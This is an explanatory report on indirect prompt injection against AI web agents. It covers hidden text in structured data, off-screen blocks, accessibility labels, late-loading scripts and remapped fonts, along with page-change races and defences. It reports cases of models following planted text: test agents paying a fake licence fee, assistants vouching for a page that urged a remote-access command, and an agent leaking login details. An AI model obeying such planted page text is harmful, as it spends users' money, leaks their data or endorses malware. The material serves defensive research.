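In July 2026, the security company Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two sites with a clearer criminal purpose. The first posed as documentation for a software library, which a programmer's AI agent might find while trying to resolve an error. The page's structured data presented a $3 licence as the fix and included a payment link. A block of text far off the left edge of the screen repeated the message. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured data extra weight because it looks like reliable labelled information, but says this will vary between agents.

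Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in an isolated environment with 26 models. Four made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test does not isolate the effect of the hidden text, because the page also openly offered the same payment to human programmers, so an agent that read only the visible text could have been misled too.

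The second site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker. Its structured data listed the real company's domain as the publisher, and a hidden block near the bottom contained instructions for AI systems to treat the site as official. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when also given the real site's content. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. Having a trustworthy page for comparison seems to matter a great deal in detecting this kind of fraud.

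Later accounts have overstated the harm. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes unauthorised payments and financial losses. The payments that Zscaler documents took place in its own test. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks it may have come from earlier attacks. A running-shoe site that Unit 42 described in March 2026 is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake documentation, so the site should not count as separate evidence that such attacks are spreading.

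### Whether models follow what they find

To test whether hidden instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 pages, each with a different instruction, and asked 13 models to summarise them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response including its headers, and a structured snapshot made with Playwright. The researchers read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

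| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Run ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text had the highest compliance rate, 8.0%. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the pattern to clues that HTML preserves and plain text removes. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or has its display switched off, which may make a model less likely to follow it. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other part of the page.

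The errors make this difficult to confirm for HTML and raw responses. Both forms are long, and some pages exceeded a model's input limit. A run that fails before the model answers counts as non-compliance, which lowers the measured rate. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4% and the raw-response figure to about 0.3%. But failures were most common among small models, which were also the most likely to follow the instructions, so the completed runs may understate compliance.

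Snapshots offer a cleaner comparison with plain text because few of those runs failed, so errors cannot account for the difference between 1.1% and 3.9%. However, some of the snapshots may not have contained the instruction. Playwright's snapshots normally leave out elements with their display switched off, just as the accessibility tree left out the teapot's returns policy. Plain text also leaves out headers and comments. The published rates do not separate pages where a model ignored the instruction from pages where it never received it, so the 3.9% may understate how often models obey hidden text that reaches them.

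The two commercial models identified the injection in 25.1% of their runs, more often than the other groups. In six runs across the study, a model recognised the instruction but followed it anyway. The models were only asked to write summaries. An agent that can send mail or spend money might behave differently, and its mistakes would do more harm.

In a very small test that was closer to real use, Saxton (2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*) published an imitation council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it. They were in a comment, an image's alternative text, an element with its display off, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element and a visible note to AI assistants. The instructions included creating a file, emailing private settings and saying that a £52 subscription was free.

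The text extractor dropped the comment and the alternative text, but the other four instructions reached the model as ordinary sentences. Saxton then asked the system, which runs on Claude, about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could write files and send mail. Each time, it gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, messages and agents, and found none. A static scanner would have read all six instructions, while a resident looking up the collection day would have seen only the note.

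## Text that appears only after scripts run, after scrolling or after a delay

All the text on Saxton's council page was in the file that the server sent. Many other pages fill in part of their text later, so what they contain depends on when somebody reads them. Many tools treat a page as loaded once the browser signals that it has fetched the files listed in the source, but scripts can keep running after that. A shop page with a live stock count never reaches a final version, so every scanner and agent has to choose when to read it.

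Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly survey of the web, gives a rough idea of how much text scripts add. The median desktop home page had 340 words in the HTML from the server and 413 visible words after scripts had run, a gap of about 18%. On phones the counts were 316 and 378, a gap of 16%. These gaps are between medians, so they don't show how much text any one page gained. Pages with few words seem to depend more on scripts. At the tenth percentile, the desktop gap was 37%, up from 28% a year earlier.

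Structured data often carried hidden instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' study. Half of home pages have structured data, but only 2% add it with a script, so a static scanner, which doesn't run scripts, can find nearly all of it.

### Text that scripts insert

Some sites send an HTML file with almost no content and let a script build the page. Google's *Understand the JavaScript SEO basics* describes this as the app shell model. A static scanner gets the shell and the script's code, which may or may not contain the text that the finished page displays.

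Google's crawler, Googlebot, first fetches a page's source and collects the links, then queues the page for rendering. The page may wait a few seconds or longer before Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, runs its scripts. Google then indexes the resulting HTML, but warns site owners that not all crawlers can run scripts.

The main reason to skip rendering is that it is slow. *Web Price Extraction* (2026), a study of tools that collect prices from shops, cites measurements in which starting the browser took about 13% of the total time, rendering 85% and extracting the data 2%. Web archivists had met the same problem earlier. *The Memento Tracer Framework* (2019) recounts a comparison by Brunelle and colleagues in which a browser-based crawler found many more addresses than an ordinary one but took far longer.

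Rendering only the pages that already look interesting saves time. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) searched about 6.1 million public web addresses for leaked private data. They filtered the addresses by wording and structure, then discarded dead links and error pages, which left 149,450 (2.5%) to render. This is sensible for finding leaks, because the address often shows signs of them, but an injected instruction may not leave any trace in the address, so this kind of filter could miss it.

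Running the scripts doesn't guarantee the full text either. Google's *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems* lists several limits of its renderer. It may skip files that it classifies as unnecessary for the main content, or run an outdated copy of a script. It declines requests for permission to use a camera, and it clears cookies and stored data between pages. It also can't receive content over WebSockets, the connections that sites keep open for live updates. If the teapot shop sent its "3 left" notice that way, a shopper's browser would show it, but Google's renderer would miss it however long it waited.

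Scripts can also hide text. Some paywalls send the whole article, then use a script to hide it until the site confirms the reader's subscription. Google warns publishers that this is an unreliable way to limit access. A static scanner or a simple text extractor gets the full article, while a person without a subscription sees only the part the script leaves visible.

### How long a scanner should wait

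A page often appears before all of its content has loaded. *Web Price Extraction* describes a product page that turns grey after the shopper interacts with it and shows the new price only when the server replies. A rendering scanner with a fixed waiting time records the new price if the reply arrives within that time. Otherwise it records the old price or a loading sign.

Ramadan and colleagues waited five seconds on each page. In a test of 10,000 randomly chosen addresses, waiting ten seconds revealed less than 1.96% more leaks. Stopping at five was reasonable because the gain was small and five more seconds on each of their 149,450 pages would have added about 208 hours of browser time, though many browsers can run at once.

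It is less reassuring for security, because the leaks were accidents that nobody had timed to escape a scan. Unit 42 found that some live pages assembled hidden text in the browser at run time, after early scans would have ended. If a page's owner can guess a scanner's fixed time limit, they can delay text until after it. Khodayari and colleagues allowed 30 seconds, which catches more late text but adds a lot of scanning time for a service that has to check millions of pages.

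An agent's second snapshot of a page may include text that had not appeared when the first was taken. By then, a scanner that loaded the page once has already classified it.

### Images and frames outside the window

With lazy loading, a browser waits to fetch an image until the reader scrolls near it, which saves data and makes the page appear sooner. About 26% of images use the browser's built-in lazy loading, according to Web Almanac. Chrome starts fetching these images when they are 1,250 pixels from the visible area on a fast connection and 2,500 on a slow one, according to Google's web.dev guide *Browser-level image lazy loading for the web*.

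If the teapot page has a second photo 3,000 pixels down and the browser window is 800 pixels high, the photo starts 2,200 pixels below the bottom of the window. Chrome fetches it at once on a slow connection, but on a fast one it waits until the shopper has scrolled 950 pixels. Two rendering scanners with the same software and waiting time could therefore save different pictures of the page if their connection speeds differ.

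A static scanner gets the photo's address and alternative text but not the picture itself. A rendering scanner that doesn't scroll may also miss the picture, and an agent that scrolls gets it only if it scrolls far enough. An agent that finds the price near the top of the page may have no reason to scroll further.

Lazy loading works only with scripts switched on, so a browser with scripts off fetches images immediately. Printing a page also makes the browser load every image and frame immediately. According to web.dev, the major browsers don't fetch a lazy-loaded image hidden with `display: none`, but do fetch one that is transparent.

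A frame is a box that shows a separate web page, such as a video player or a social media post, with its own source and scripts. web.dev's *Lazy load images and &lt;iframe&gt; elements* explains that a browser can delay loading that entire page, which is called lazy loading. The outer page's source contains the frame's address but usually none of its text, so a static scanner would have to fetch the second page separately. Web Almanac found lazy-loaded frames on roughly 13% of pages. The real share may be higher, because advertising and video companies often use scripts to insert frames after the page has loaded, and a survey can miss those frames' settings.

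A scanner can load much of the text that normally appears after scrolling by using a very tall window. Google's *Fix lazy-loaded content* states that Google Search does not interact with pages, so content should load when it becomes visible and not depend on a scroll or a click. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tends To Not Watch For Scroll Events* (2021) reports a video in which John Mueller of Google explained that the renderer uses an extremely tall window and gives the page time to load whatever would be visible in it. Ramadan and colleagues likewise stretched the window to the full height of each page. The method fails when a script loads text only in response to actual scrolling.

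### Lists that keep growing and panels that start empty

A tall window is less useful for lists that grow as the reader scrolls. If the teapot has 200 customer reviews and the page loads ten at a time, the source may contain the first ten. A rendering scanner might get ten more if its window reaches the bottom of the list. An agent that scrolls through five batches after the first receives 60 reviews, including the 45th, which no scanner has checked. Anyone can write a review, so an outsider could use one to put text in front of an agent without controlling the site.

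Google describes numbered pages, a "load more" button and endless scrolling as common designs for long lists. Its crawler follows ordinary links but does not press buttons or trigger scripts that update the current page. For endless scrolling, Google asks site owners to give each batch of items its own permanent address and link the addresses in order, so that the crawler can collect the batches as separate pages. If the addresses differ only after the # sign, the crawler may treat them all as one page and stop.

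Some panels also start empty. The teapot's returns policy was already in the page's source, but hidden. A shop could instead fetch the policy only when somebody clicks "Returns". web.dev recommends a similar technique, called a facade, for videos and chat windows. The page first shows a still picture or an imitation button, then loads the real video or chat window when somebody clicks it or, sometimes, holds the pointer over it. Until then, neither kind of scanner has the contents, and neither does an agent. A scanner could click everything it finds, but clicks may also place orders or send messages.

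The table describes the case where the server sends everyone the same file, which doesn't always happen. The rendering scanner has a window of normal height, waits five seconds and doesn't scroll or click. The agent uses a live browser and receives both text and screenshots.

| Content | Static scanner | Rendering scanner | Scrolling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text a script inserts at once | script code | text | text |
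| Text fetched after loading | script code | text, if it arrives within 5 seconds | text, if it arrives before a snapshot |
| Lazy image | address, alternative text | the same, plus the picture if close to the window | picture, after scrolling to it |
| Lazy frame | address | address, plus the framed page if close to the window | framed page, after scrolling to it |
| Endless list | first batch, if in the source | first batch, perhaps another | each batch it scrolls to |
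| Panel filled on opening | button | button | button, then the contents after a click |

### When the page changes before the click

A page may change while an agent's model is generating its next action, as with the advertisement on the *Forbes* home page. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed a desktop agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the time between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

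Suppose a user tells an agent to buy the teapot if it costs no more than £22.

- At second 0, the agent reads the page. The price is £20, so it decides to buy.
- At second 4, a script refreshes the price to £24.
- At second 6, the agent clicks "Buy".

The shop hasn't attacked anyone, and the agent clicked the button it meant to click. It has still broken the user's limit.

Jiang and colleagues define this problem formally. Let s_c be the state of the page at check time, when the agent takes its snapshot, and s_u the state at use time, when the action reaches the page. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The page is vulnerable when

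s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The first half of the definition is true very often, since a clock or a rotating banner is enough to change the state. The second half requires the change to affect what the action does. In the example, "Buy" meant a purchase at £20 at second 0 and at £24 at second 6. The definition doesn't require harm. A fall in price to £18 would also have changed what the click did, but in the user's favour.

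Operating systems have long had the same problem with files. A program checks a file by name and later opens it by name, and in between an attacker can swap in a different file. Programmers can often prevent this by opening the file first and then checking the open file, or by combining the check and the opening in one step. Browsers offer agents no general way to combine checking and clicking, and an agent can't stop a page from changing while it decides what to do.

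Jiang and colleagues divide the changes into three kinds. Interface changes move, cover or replace something on the page, as when a subscription box appears where a link was. Data changes alter a price, a stock count or a bid without changing the layout. In the third kind, something expires before the agent submits it, such as a one-time password or a visual puzzle. An agent that is too slow on every retry may never get past that step.

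The DYNWEB benchmark has nine pages built for the test and five real websites. Each built page changes on a fixed schedule and comes with a simple instruction and a rule for deciding whether the agent failed. On one, the agent is told to buy a plane ticket at $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has had time to read it. On the real websites, the changing content is the rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, a share price on Yahoo Finance, the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google spreadsheet that several people edit at once.

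All ten open-source agents failed on at least some of these pages. The numbers below are totals of the published results, with one test for each combination of agent and page.

| How the agent acts | Interface changes | Data changes | Expiring steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at a screen position (7 agents) | failed 35 of 35 | failed 49 of 49 | failed 14 of 14 |
| Names a page element (3 agents) | failed 0 of 15 | failed 21 of 21 | failed 6 of 6 |

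That makes 125 failures in 140 tests. Only Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use resisted interface changes. If an advertisement covers a link, a click at the link's old position hits the advertisement, but a command that names the link either reaches it or fails. How an agent acts made more difference than what it reads. Midscene receives the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every test. Naming the element doesn't help with the teapot, because the "Buy" button is still the right button.

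These numbers show that the failures are easy to produce, but they don't measure how often the failures happen in everyday use. The researchers chose the schedule on the built pages. The task on the two live-price sites was to report the current price, which a person who took ten seconds to answer would often get wrong too. The ticket page also doesn't show the new price after the agent clicks to buy, whereas a shop that displays the total before payment gives the agent another chance to stop. Jiang and colleagues scored only whether the action went wrong, not what harm might follow.

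### Checking again just before acting

The proposed remedy is to monitor the page while the model selects an action. When the agent takes its snapshot, the browser starts recording changes to the DOM and to the size of visible elements. Just before the action, the agent's software checks the record. If it contains any changes, the software cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise, the action goes ahead. On the teapot page, the software would find the price change from second 4 and cancel the click at second 6.

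Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent, which had failed all 14 cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. With the check, every run succeeded. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Instructing the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because it still chose its action from the old snapshot.

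A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. If the teapot's check ran at second 5.87, a price change at 5.9 would still go undetected. If planning is equally likely to take any time between a and b seconds, an attacker's best chance of hitting a w-second gap is w/(b − a). Planning took about 10 to 15 seconds in the tests, which gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, a page that changed at a fixed moment succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts, and one that changed at a random moment succeeded three times. The chance is low for a single purchase, but a busy page could get many attempts.

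A check that blocks perfectly can still keep the agent from finishing its work. If a price refreshes every few seconds and the model needs ten to plan, the check will nearly always find a change and cancel the action. The test counts each cancellation as a success. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as new advertisements, can cause unnecessary pauses, but they didn't measure how many. The check also can't detect that a price has changed on the shop's server while the page still shows £20.

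Comparing screenshots can miss changes to a page's DOM. Xu tested a check that compares the area around the click, the whole screen and the list of open windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that used notifications or other windows, but almost none that altered the DOM without changing the picture. Xu's attacker could already run programs on the user's computer, which is more access than a website owner has. Even so, the result suggests that an agent that clicks by screenshot also needs a way to detect DOM changes.

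Closing the last gap would require a change to browsers. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent send an action with a condition attached. The browser would check the condition and, if it held, perform the action in the same step. For example, the agent could click "Buy" on the condition that the price is still £20. At second 6 the condition would fail, so the browser would refuse the click and the agent would have to read the page again.

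## The accessibility tree as a separate view

Agents that click a button by naming it often get the name from the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers and other assistive technology. The tree omits some of what is on the screen and includes some text that isn't, so these agents get a different view of the page than a sighted person does.

Some assistive tools used to infer what was on the screen. According to Myers, a writer on web accessibility, this was error-prone, and the tools could misinterpret unfamiliar kinds of controls. With an accessibility tree, the browser supplies a description of each element, so the screen reader doesn't have to infer it.

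### Which elements enter the tree

The rules come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. One of them, ARIA, defines attributes that developers add to a page to describe its elements to assistive technology. The latest draft, *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026), describes the tree and the DOM as parallel structures. The browser creates an entry in the tree for each DOM element that assistive technology needs, such as one that has a label or whose state can change.

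The accessibility tree normally leaves out hidden elements, but text can be invisible on the screen without counting as hidden. Under W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), an element is hidden if a style rule turns off its display or visibility, or if the developer has given it the aria-hidden attribute. Transparent text doesn't count as hidden, because people can still select and copy it. Text that is off screen or behind another object doesn't count either, and the definition doesn't mention size or colour.

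The tree therefore filters the source only partly. It omits nearly everything that browsers never display, such as response headers, comments and structured data, where Khodayari and colleagues found most of the instructions to AI. It is much less effective at removing text hidden by style rules. Of the 2,703 instructions in HTML elements that they judged non-visible, only 281 had their display or visibility switched off. The other 90% or so could have entered the tree, unless aria-hidden applied to them.

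W3C warns developers that static checks alone cannot confirm that interactive content is accessible. A static scanner has the same difficulty predicting what the accessibility tree will contain.

Browsers also have some discretion over what the accessibility tree includes. W3C lists some elements that browsers must leave out and others that they should leave out. WICG, a community group that develops proposals for web standards, has argued for a separate specification of the tree so that browser makers can build it consistently.

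### How an element gets its role and name

An element's role normally comes from its HTML tag, so a button tag produces a button in the tree. A developer can also assign a role with ARIA, and in most cases the browser must use that role. This is useful because developers often build buttons out of plain boxes, which have no suitable role by default. However, browsers don't check that an element with the checkbox role behaves like a checkbox, so an agent that reads "checkbox" is relying on the developer's description.

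To compute a name, the browser checks several possible sources in order and normally uses the first that supplies any text. The table lists the main sources.

| Order | Source of the name | Example from the teapot shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another element that this one points to (aria-labelledby) | The quantity box takes its name from the word "Quantity" above it |
| 2 | A label written into the tag (aria-label) | The basket button is "Add to basket" |
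| 3 | HTML's own labels and alternative text | The photo is "blue enamel teapot" |
| 4 | The element's contents, for roles that allow this | The link is "Returns" |
| 5 | A tooltip | A printer icon with no other label is "Print this page" |

Because of this order, a label can replace text on the screen. If a button displays "Buy" but has the label "Buy the blue teapot", its name in the tree is the longer phrase. A name can also include a value the user has typed. For example, a tick box might read "Remind me in 3 days", with the 3 in a small text box. If the user changes the 3 to 5, the tick box's name changes too.

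An element's contents include text added by a style sheet, such as the "New" before the teapot's name. If the teapot's name is a heading, the browser adds "New" to the heading's name in the accessibility tree. The tree can therefore contain words that a search of the DOM would miss.

Hidden text can still appear in the accessibility tree as another element's label. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* has a visible heading, "Accessibility Conformance Testing rules", that takes its name from a second heading, "ACT rules", hidden with `display: none`. The hidden heading has no entry of its own in the tree. A sighted person reads the full title, while a screen reader gets the abbreviation. A scanner that skips undisplayed text would miss the name received by an agent that reads the tree.

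The standard's rules for using hidden content in accessible names have been difficult to get right. Igalia's *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023) describes problems in the specification that an engineer found while maintaining Chromium's accessibility code. The current draft requires browsers to include everything inside a hidden element in the name when a label points directly to that element.

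### Where the tree and the screen disagree

The University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* lists some style rules that hide text on the screen but keep it in the accessibility tree. It also lists aria-hidden, which removes content from the tree but leaves it visible. The next table applies W3C's rules to a fuller version of the teapot page.

| Item | Screen | Accessibility tree | HTML source |
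|---|---|---|---|
| Basket button | drawing of a basket | "Add to basket" | label in the tag |
| Floral border, a picture with empty alternative text | border | nothing | file name |
| Customer rating | four and a half gold stars | "Rated 4.5 out of 5" | the text and the stars' markup |
| Second copy of the price, marked aria-hidden | "£20" | nothing | "£20" |
| Folded returns policy | nothing | nothing | full text |
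| Delivery notice that is about to fade in | nothing | "Free delivery" | "Free delivery" |
| "New" from the style sheet | "New" | part of the heading's name | nothing |

The rating uses both methods. The developer has marked the stars aria-hidden because a screen reader might otherwise announce five separate pictures. The developer has also added a sentence that only screen readers receive. *Hiding and updating content*, on web.dev, gives a standard way to add such a sentence, which is to put it in a one-pixel box far off the left edge of the page.

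MDN's *ARIA* guide to the aria-hidden attribute recommends it for decoration, repeated text and collapsed menus. The attribute removes an element and everything inside it from the accessibility tree without changing what appears on screen. If a developer hides a whole panel this way as decoration and the panel also contains a delivery charge, sighted shoppers can read the charge, but an agent that relies on the tree never receives it.

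Careless use of aria-hidden can also remove a working control from the accessibility tree. In an example from W3C, a text box sits inside an aria-hidden element. A user can still reach the box with the Tab key and type in it, but a screen reader has nothing to announce.

The accessibility tree can indicate that a page has content that hasn't loaded. When a page loads a long list in batches, ARIA lets the developer state each item's position and the size of the full list. The tenth teapot review can appear as item 10 of 200 while the remaining 190 are still on the server. The tree would show an agent that more reviews exist, but neither the agent nor a scanner would have their text.

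W3C also counts content as visible to a sighted person if making it fully transparent would change any pixel on the page, including parts a reader has to scroll to. By this test, text below the first screen is visible and white text on white is not. This avoids the problem with Khodayari and colleagues' rule about the browser window. But almost-white text on white passes, because making it transparent would change some pixels, even if nobody could read the words.

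Whether text is hidden also depends on who is using the page. A blind shopper's screen reader can announce the off-screen rating, and it would announce an off-screen instruction to AI in the same way. A blind person could therefore discover an instruction that sighted people can't see.

### Why agents read a tree made for screen readers

Screen readers and language models both need a page as text, with its controls identified. The programmer Willison (2025) observed that AI agents share many characteristics with assistive technology and benefit from the same features.

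The accessibility tree is shorter than the full DOM, and a tool can link each entry to an element the agent can click. In Playwright's snapshots, an entry's reference works only until the page changes. If the model uses an old reference, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot. Snapshots can include elements inside frames.

An agent may not read the whole accessibility tree. Playwright can limit how many levels a snapshot includes, return a single branch, or search for a phrase and return only the matching entries with a few lines around them. A check of one agent's snapshot may therefore miss text that another agent reads with the same tool.

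In Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026), Google tells site owners that the accessibility tree is agents' "primary data model". Google's website-testing tool, Lighthouse, now has checks for agents. According to Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, these include whether every interactive element has a name, whether roles and parent-child relationships are valid, and whether any working control is missing from the tree. None of these checks compares a control's name with what is on the screen, so a button with a misleading name could pass.

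"Primary" may overstate how much agents depend on the tree. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, also from Google, describes modern agents as combining the DOM and the accessibility tree with a screenshot of the page. A plain box that works as a button may look like any other box in the DOM, and a screenshot shows where the button is but not what it will do. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes web agents as often using structured text and screenshots together.

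OpenAI made the best-known statement about agents and ARIA when it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Its FAQ, *Publishers and Developers*, said that Atlas used ARIA labels and roles to interpret a page's structure and controls, and advised site owners to add descriptive roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms.

The statement is now out of date, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas no longer receives updates. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI moved Atlas's functions to a browser inside its ChatGPT desktop app and another on its own servers. The advice to site owners was about Atlas, so it isn't evidence of how either of those browsers reads a page.

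Accessibility specialists also criticized the advice. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO: Making the Web Worse*, took it to mean that OpenAI regards ARIA as metadata for guiding its bots. W3C tells developers to use a suitable HTML element where one exists and to add ARIA only where none does. A site owner who adds labels mainly to attract agents could make the page worse for people who use screen readers.

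W3C groups have begun to discuss these problems. After a February 2026 meeting on AI and the web, Ran recorded a need for caution about how machines use detailed accessibility attributes, and a concern that others might misuse the information. By July, the agenda of the group responsible for ARIA included AI's effect on the group's mission, according to a W3C meeting log (2026).

### A test of injection through the tree

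Anyone who controls text in the tree can try to redirect an agent that reads it. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The test used BrowserGym, an open-source framework for web agents, which gives the model the user's request, the page's accessibility tree and a list of possible actions at each step.

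The researchers used software to tune a piece of page text to this model so that the agent would take an action they had chosen, whatever the user requested. They did this for five real websites, including a chess site and a brewery tour company's site, and tried 200 different requests on each. The agent took the chosen action in at least 83% of cases on every site. It was more likely to follow the user's request when it called for one obvious action, such as clicking a logo to return to the home page.

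Another test used copies of login pages and assumed that a malicious browser extension had added text to them. The researchers tuned the text on eight pages and then tried it on 11 others. The agent disclosed both the username and the password on three of the 11, and at least one of them on six (55%). An extension with that much access could often read the login details itself, so the attack adds less practical risk than the 55% suggests.

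These results are a poor guide to how well such attacks work on current products. The model, which Meta released in July 2024, has only eight billion parameters. The tuned text failed on the two other models Johnson and colleagues tried, Llama 2 and Mistral, which are of similar size. Models rarely followed the real-world instructions that Khodayari and colleagues gave them in snapshots.

The study shows that text from the tree can control an agent, but it doesn't compare the tree with raw HTML or screenshots. The 200-request tests seem to have used ready-made prompts, with the tuned text inserted among the page's content. If so, they tested how the model responds to the text, but not whether a browser would have put it in the tree.

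### The trouble with removing hidden text

One defence is to filter out text that sighted people can't see before passing the page to the agent. On the teapot page, this would also remove the button's "Add to basket" label, the photo's description and the written rating. An agent that also had a screenshot could probably recognise the drawing of a basket, but one with only the tree would have to guess what the button did or click it to find out.

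Scanners can't easily use the way text is hidden to exempt accessibility text. The standard method of hiding text meant for screen readers triggers two of the warning signs that Khodayari and colleagues used: a box no larger than one pixel and a position far outside the page. A scanner that blocked pages on those signs would penalise developers for following ordinary accessibility advice. It could also harm blind people who use an AI agent, because the agent would lose the text written for blind users.

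A narrower filter could keep the names of visible controls and remove hidden text that stands alone. This would keep "Add to basket" but lose the written rating. It would also let through any instruction placed in a control's name. W3C describes a name as a short label, but its method for computing one sets no maximum length. A filter could impose its own limit, but that could cut off the alternative text for a complicated chart, which may need several sentences.

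Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility* advises developers to consider why they are hiding something and who should have access to it before checking the method. The developer who wrote the text knows the reason, but a scanner has to infer it from the words and their surroundings. A blind shopper has a plain use for a sentence giving a product's rating, but not for one telling AI systems to recommend the shop.

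An agent with both the tree and a screenshot can also compare a control's label with its appearance. "Add to basket" fits a button with a drawing of a basket, but a paragraph addressed to AI systems would not. The agent can't make this comparison for text with no visible counterpart, such as an off-screen "Skip to content" link.

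## When text and pixels disagree: fonts, images and faint print

The page source, the DOM and the accessibility tree store words as characters, but a person reads shapes on a screen. A program that reads the characters usually gets the same text as the person, but fonts, pictures and very faint lettering can make the two differ. Using a screenshot fixes some of these mismatches but introduces others.

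### How a font changes the words on screen

A computer stores each character as a number, called its code. A font is a file that contains drawings and a table that matches each code to a drawing. To display a word, the browser looks up each code and paints the matching drawing. The font's designer can match any drawing to any code, so the code for "a" may not display as an "a".

Websites can supply their own fonts, and many do so harmlessly. Suppose the teapot shop's basket button contains the letter "b" in a font whose "b" is a picture of a basket. The shopper sees a basket, but a text extractor gets "b". A scanner has to inspect the font file or the rendered page to find out what the button looks like.

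A font that reassigns many letters can change whole sentences. The words may be readable on the screen but gibberish in the DOM, or the other way round. Checks for tiny, transparent or off-screen text don't detect this, because the text can have a normal size, colour and position.

### Eleven assistants and one page

In December 2025, LayerX, a browser security company, tested a page that looked to visitors like a video game fan site. Large text invited them to type a command on their own computer to unlock a surprise. The command would have given an attacker remote control of the machine. In the DOM, the invitation was a block of scrambled characters, readable as English only when displayed in the page's own font. The DOM also contained ordinary fan fiction, which style rules hid from visitors.

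LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All eleven missed the harmful instructions and told the user that the page was not a security concern, and more pointed questions didn't help. Many encouraged the user to follow the steps.

LayerX's evidence is too narrow to support its claim that this technique can compromise every AI system on the market. It tested only assistants that fetch and parse a page's HTML without fully rendering it. An agent working from screenshots would have received the same large letters as the visitor and could have judged them. The test also used a single page and is a year old. LayerX has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the page's address, so others could try it.

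A program that reads only characters could hardly have decoded the scrambled block, but the assistants received it, treated it as noise, and vouched for a page they had only partly understood. LayerX recommends that an assistant avoid firm verdicts when it can't render a page or analyse its fonts, and that developers compare the rendered text with the DOM.

### Security flaw or social engineering?

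LayerX reported the problem to seven companies in mid-December 2025. Five closed the report within three days, mostly because it fell outside the scope of their security bug programmes.

| Company | Outcome | Reason or response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | accepted 17 December, later fixed | opened a case and asked for the full 90 days before publication |
| Google | accepted 17 December as high priority, closed 27 January 2026 | no scenario with significant harm; too reliant on social engineering |
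| Anthropic | closed 16 December | social engineering is out of scope |
| Dia's maker | closed 16 December | an injection counts only if it leaks data or takes unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI | closed 17 December | too little impact |
| Perplexity | closed 17 December | a known limitation of language models |
| xAI | closed 17 December | problems with models are out of scope |

Social engineering means tricking people into doing the damage themselves. The companies have a point, because the assistants ran no command and leaked no data, and the attack worked only if a person typed the command. Perplexity compared it to following bad advice from any website. But the user in LayerX's scenario was wary enough to ask the assistant for a second opinion, and the wrong answer removed a reason to stop. In *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026), Malwarebytes agrees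 that the attack relies heavily on social engineering but takes it seriously because such tactics work.

Much of this disagreement is about what a bug programme should cover. Closing the reports is defensible if the programme covers only break-ins and leaks, but the assistants' answers were still wrong. Microsoft's fix shows that a company can treat the problem as a defect. LayerX suggests that Google closed the report because a fix would have taken too much effort, but this is a guess.

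Malwarebytes advises people to paste the exact command into an assistant rather than rely on the assistant's reading of the page. On a page like LayerX's, copying the command would pick up the scrambled characters from the DOM, and the pasted nonsense would warn the user that something was wrong. Typing the command by hand would give the assistant the words shown on screen.

### Fonts that carry instructions to the model

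A font can also show people harmless text while the underlying characters spell out an instruction. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues tested this with web pages and PDF files in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025). Some of the instructions were meant to steer the model's answer towards a corporate slogan, others towards a political view.

On web pages, the slogan instructions succeeded 46.67% of the time and the political ones 20%. In PDFs, the rates were 70% and 63.33%. Instructions worked better near the top of a document than near the bottom, and better when repeated. GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible of the six models, with rates of 76.67% and 80%.

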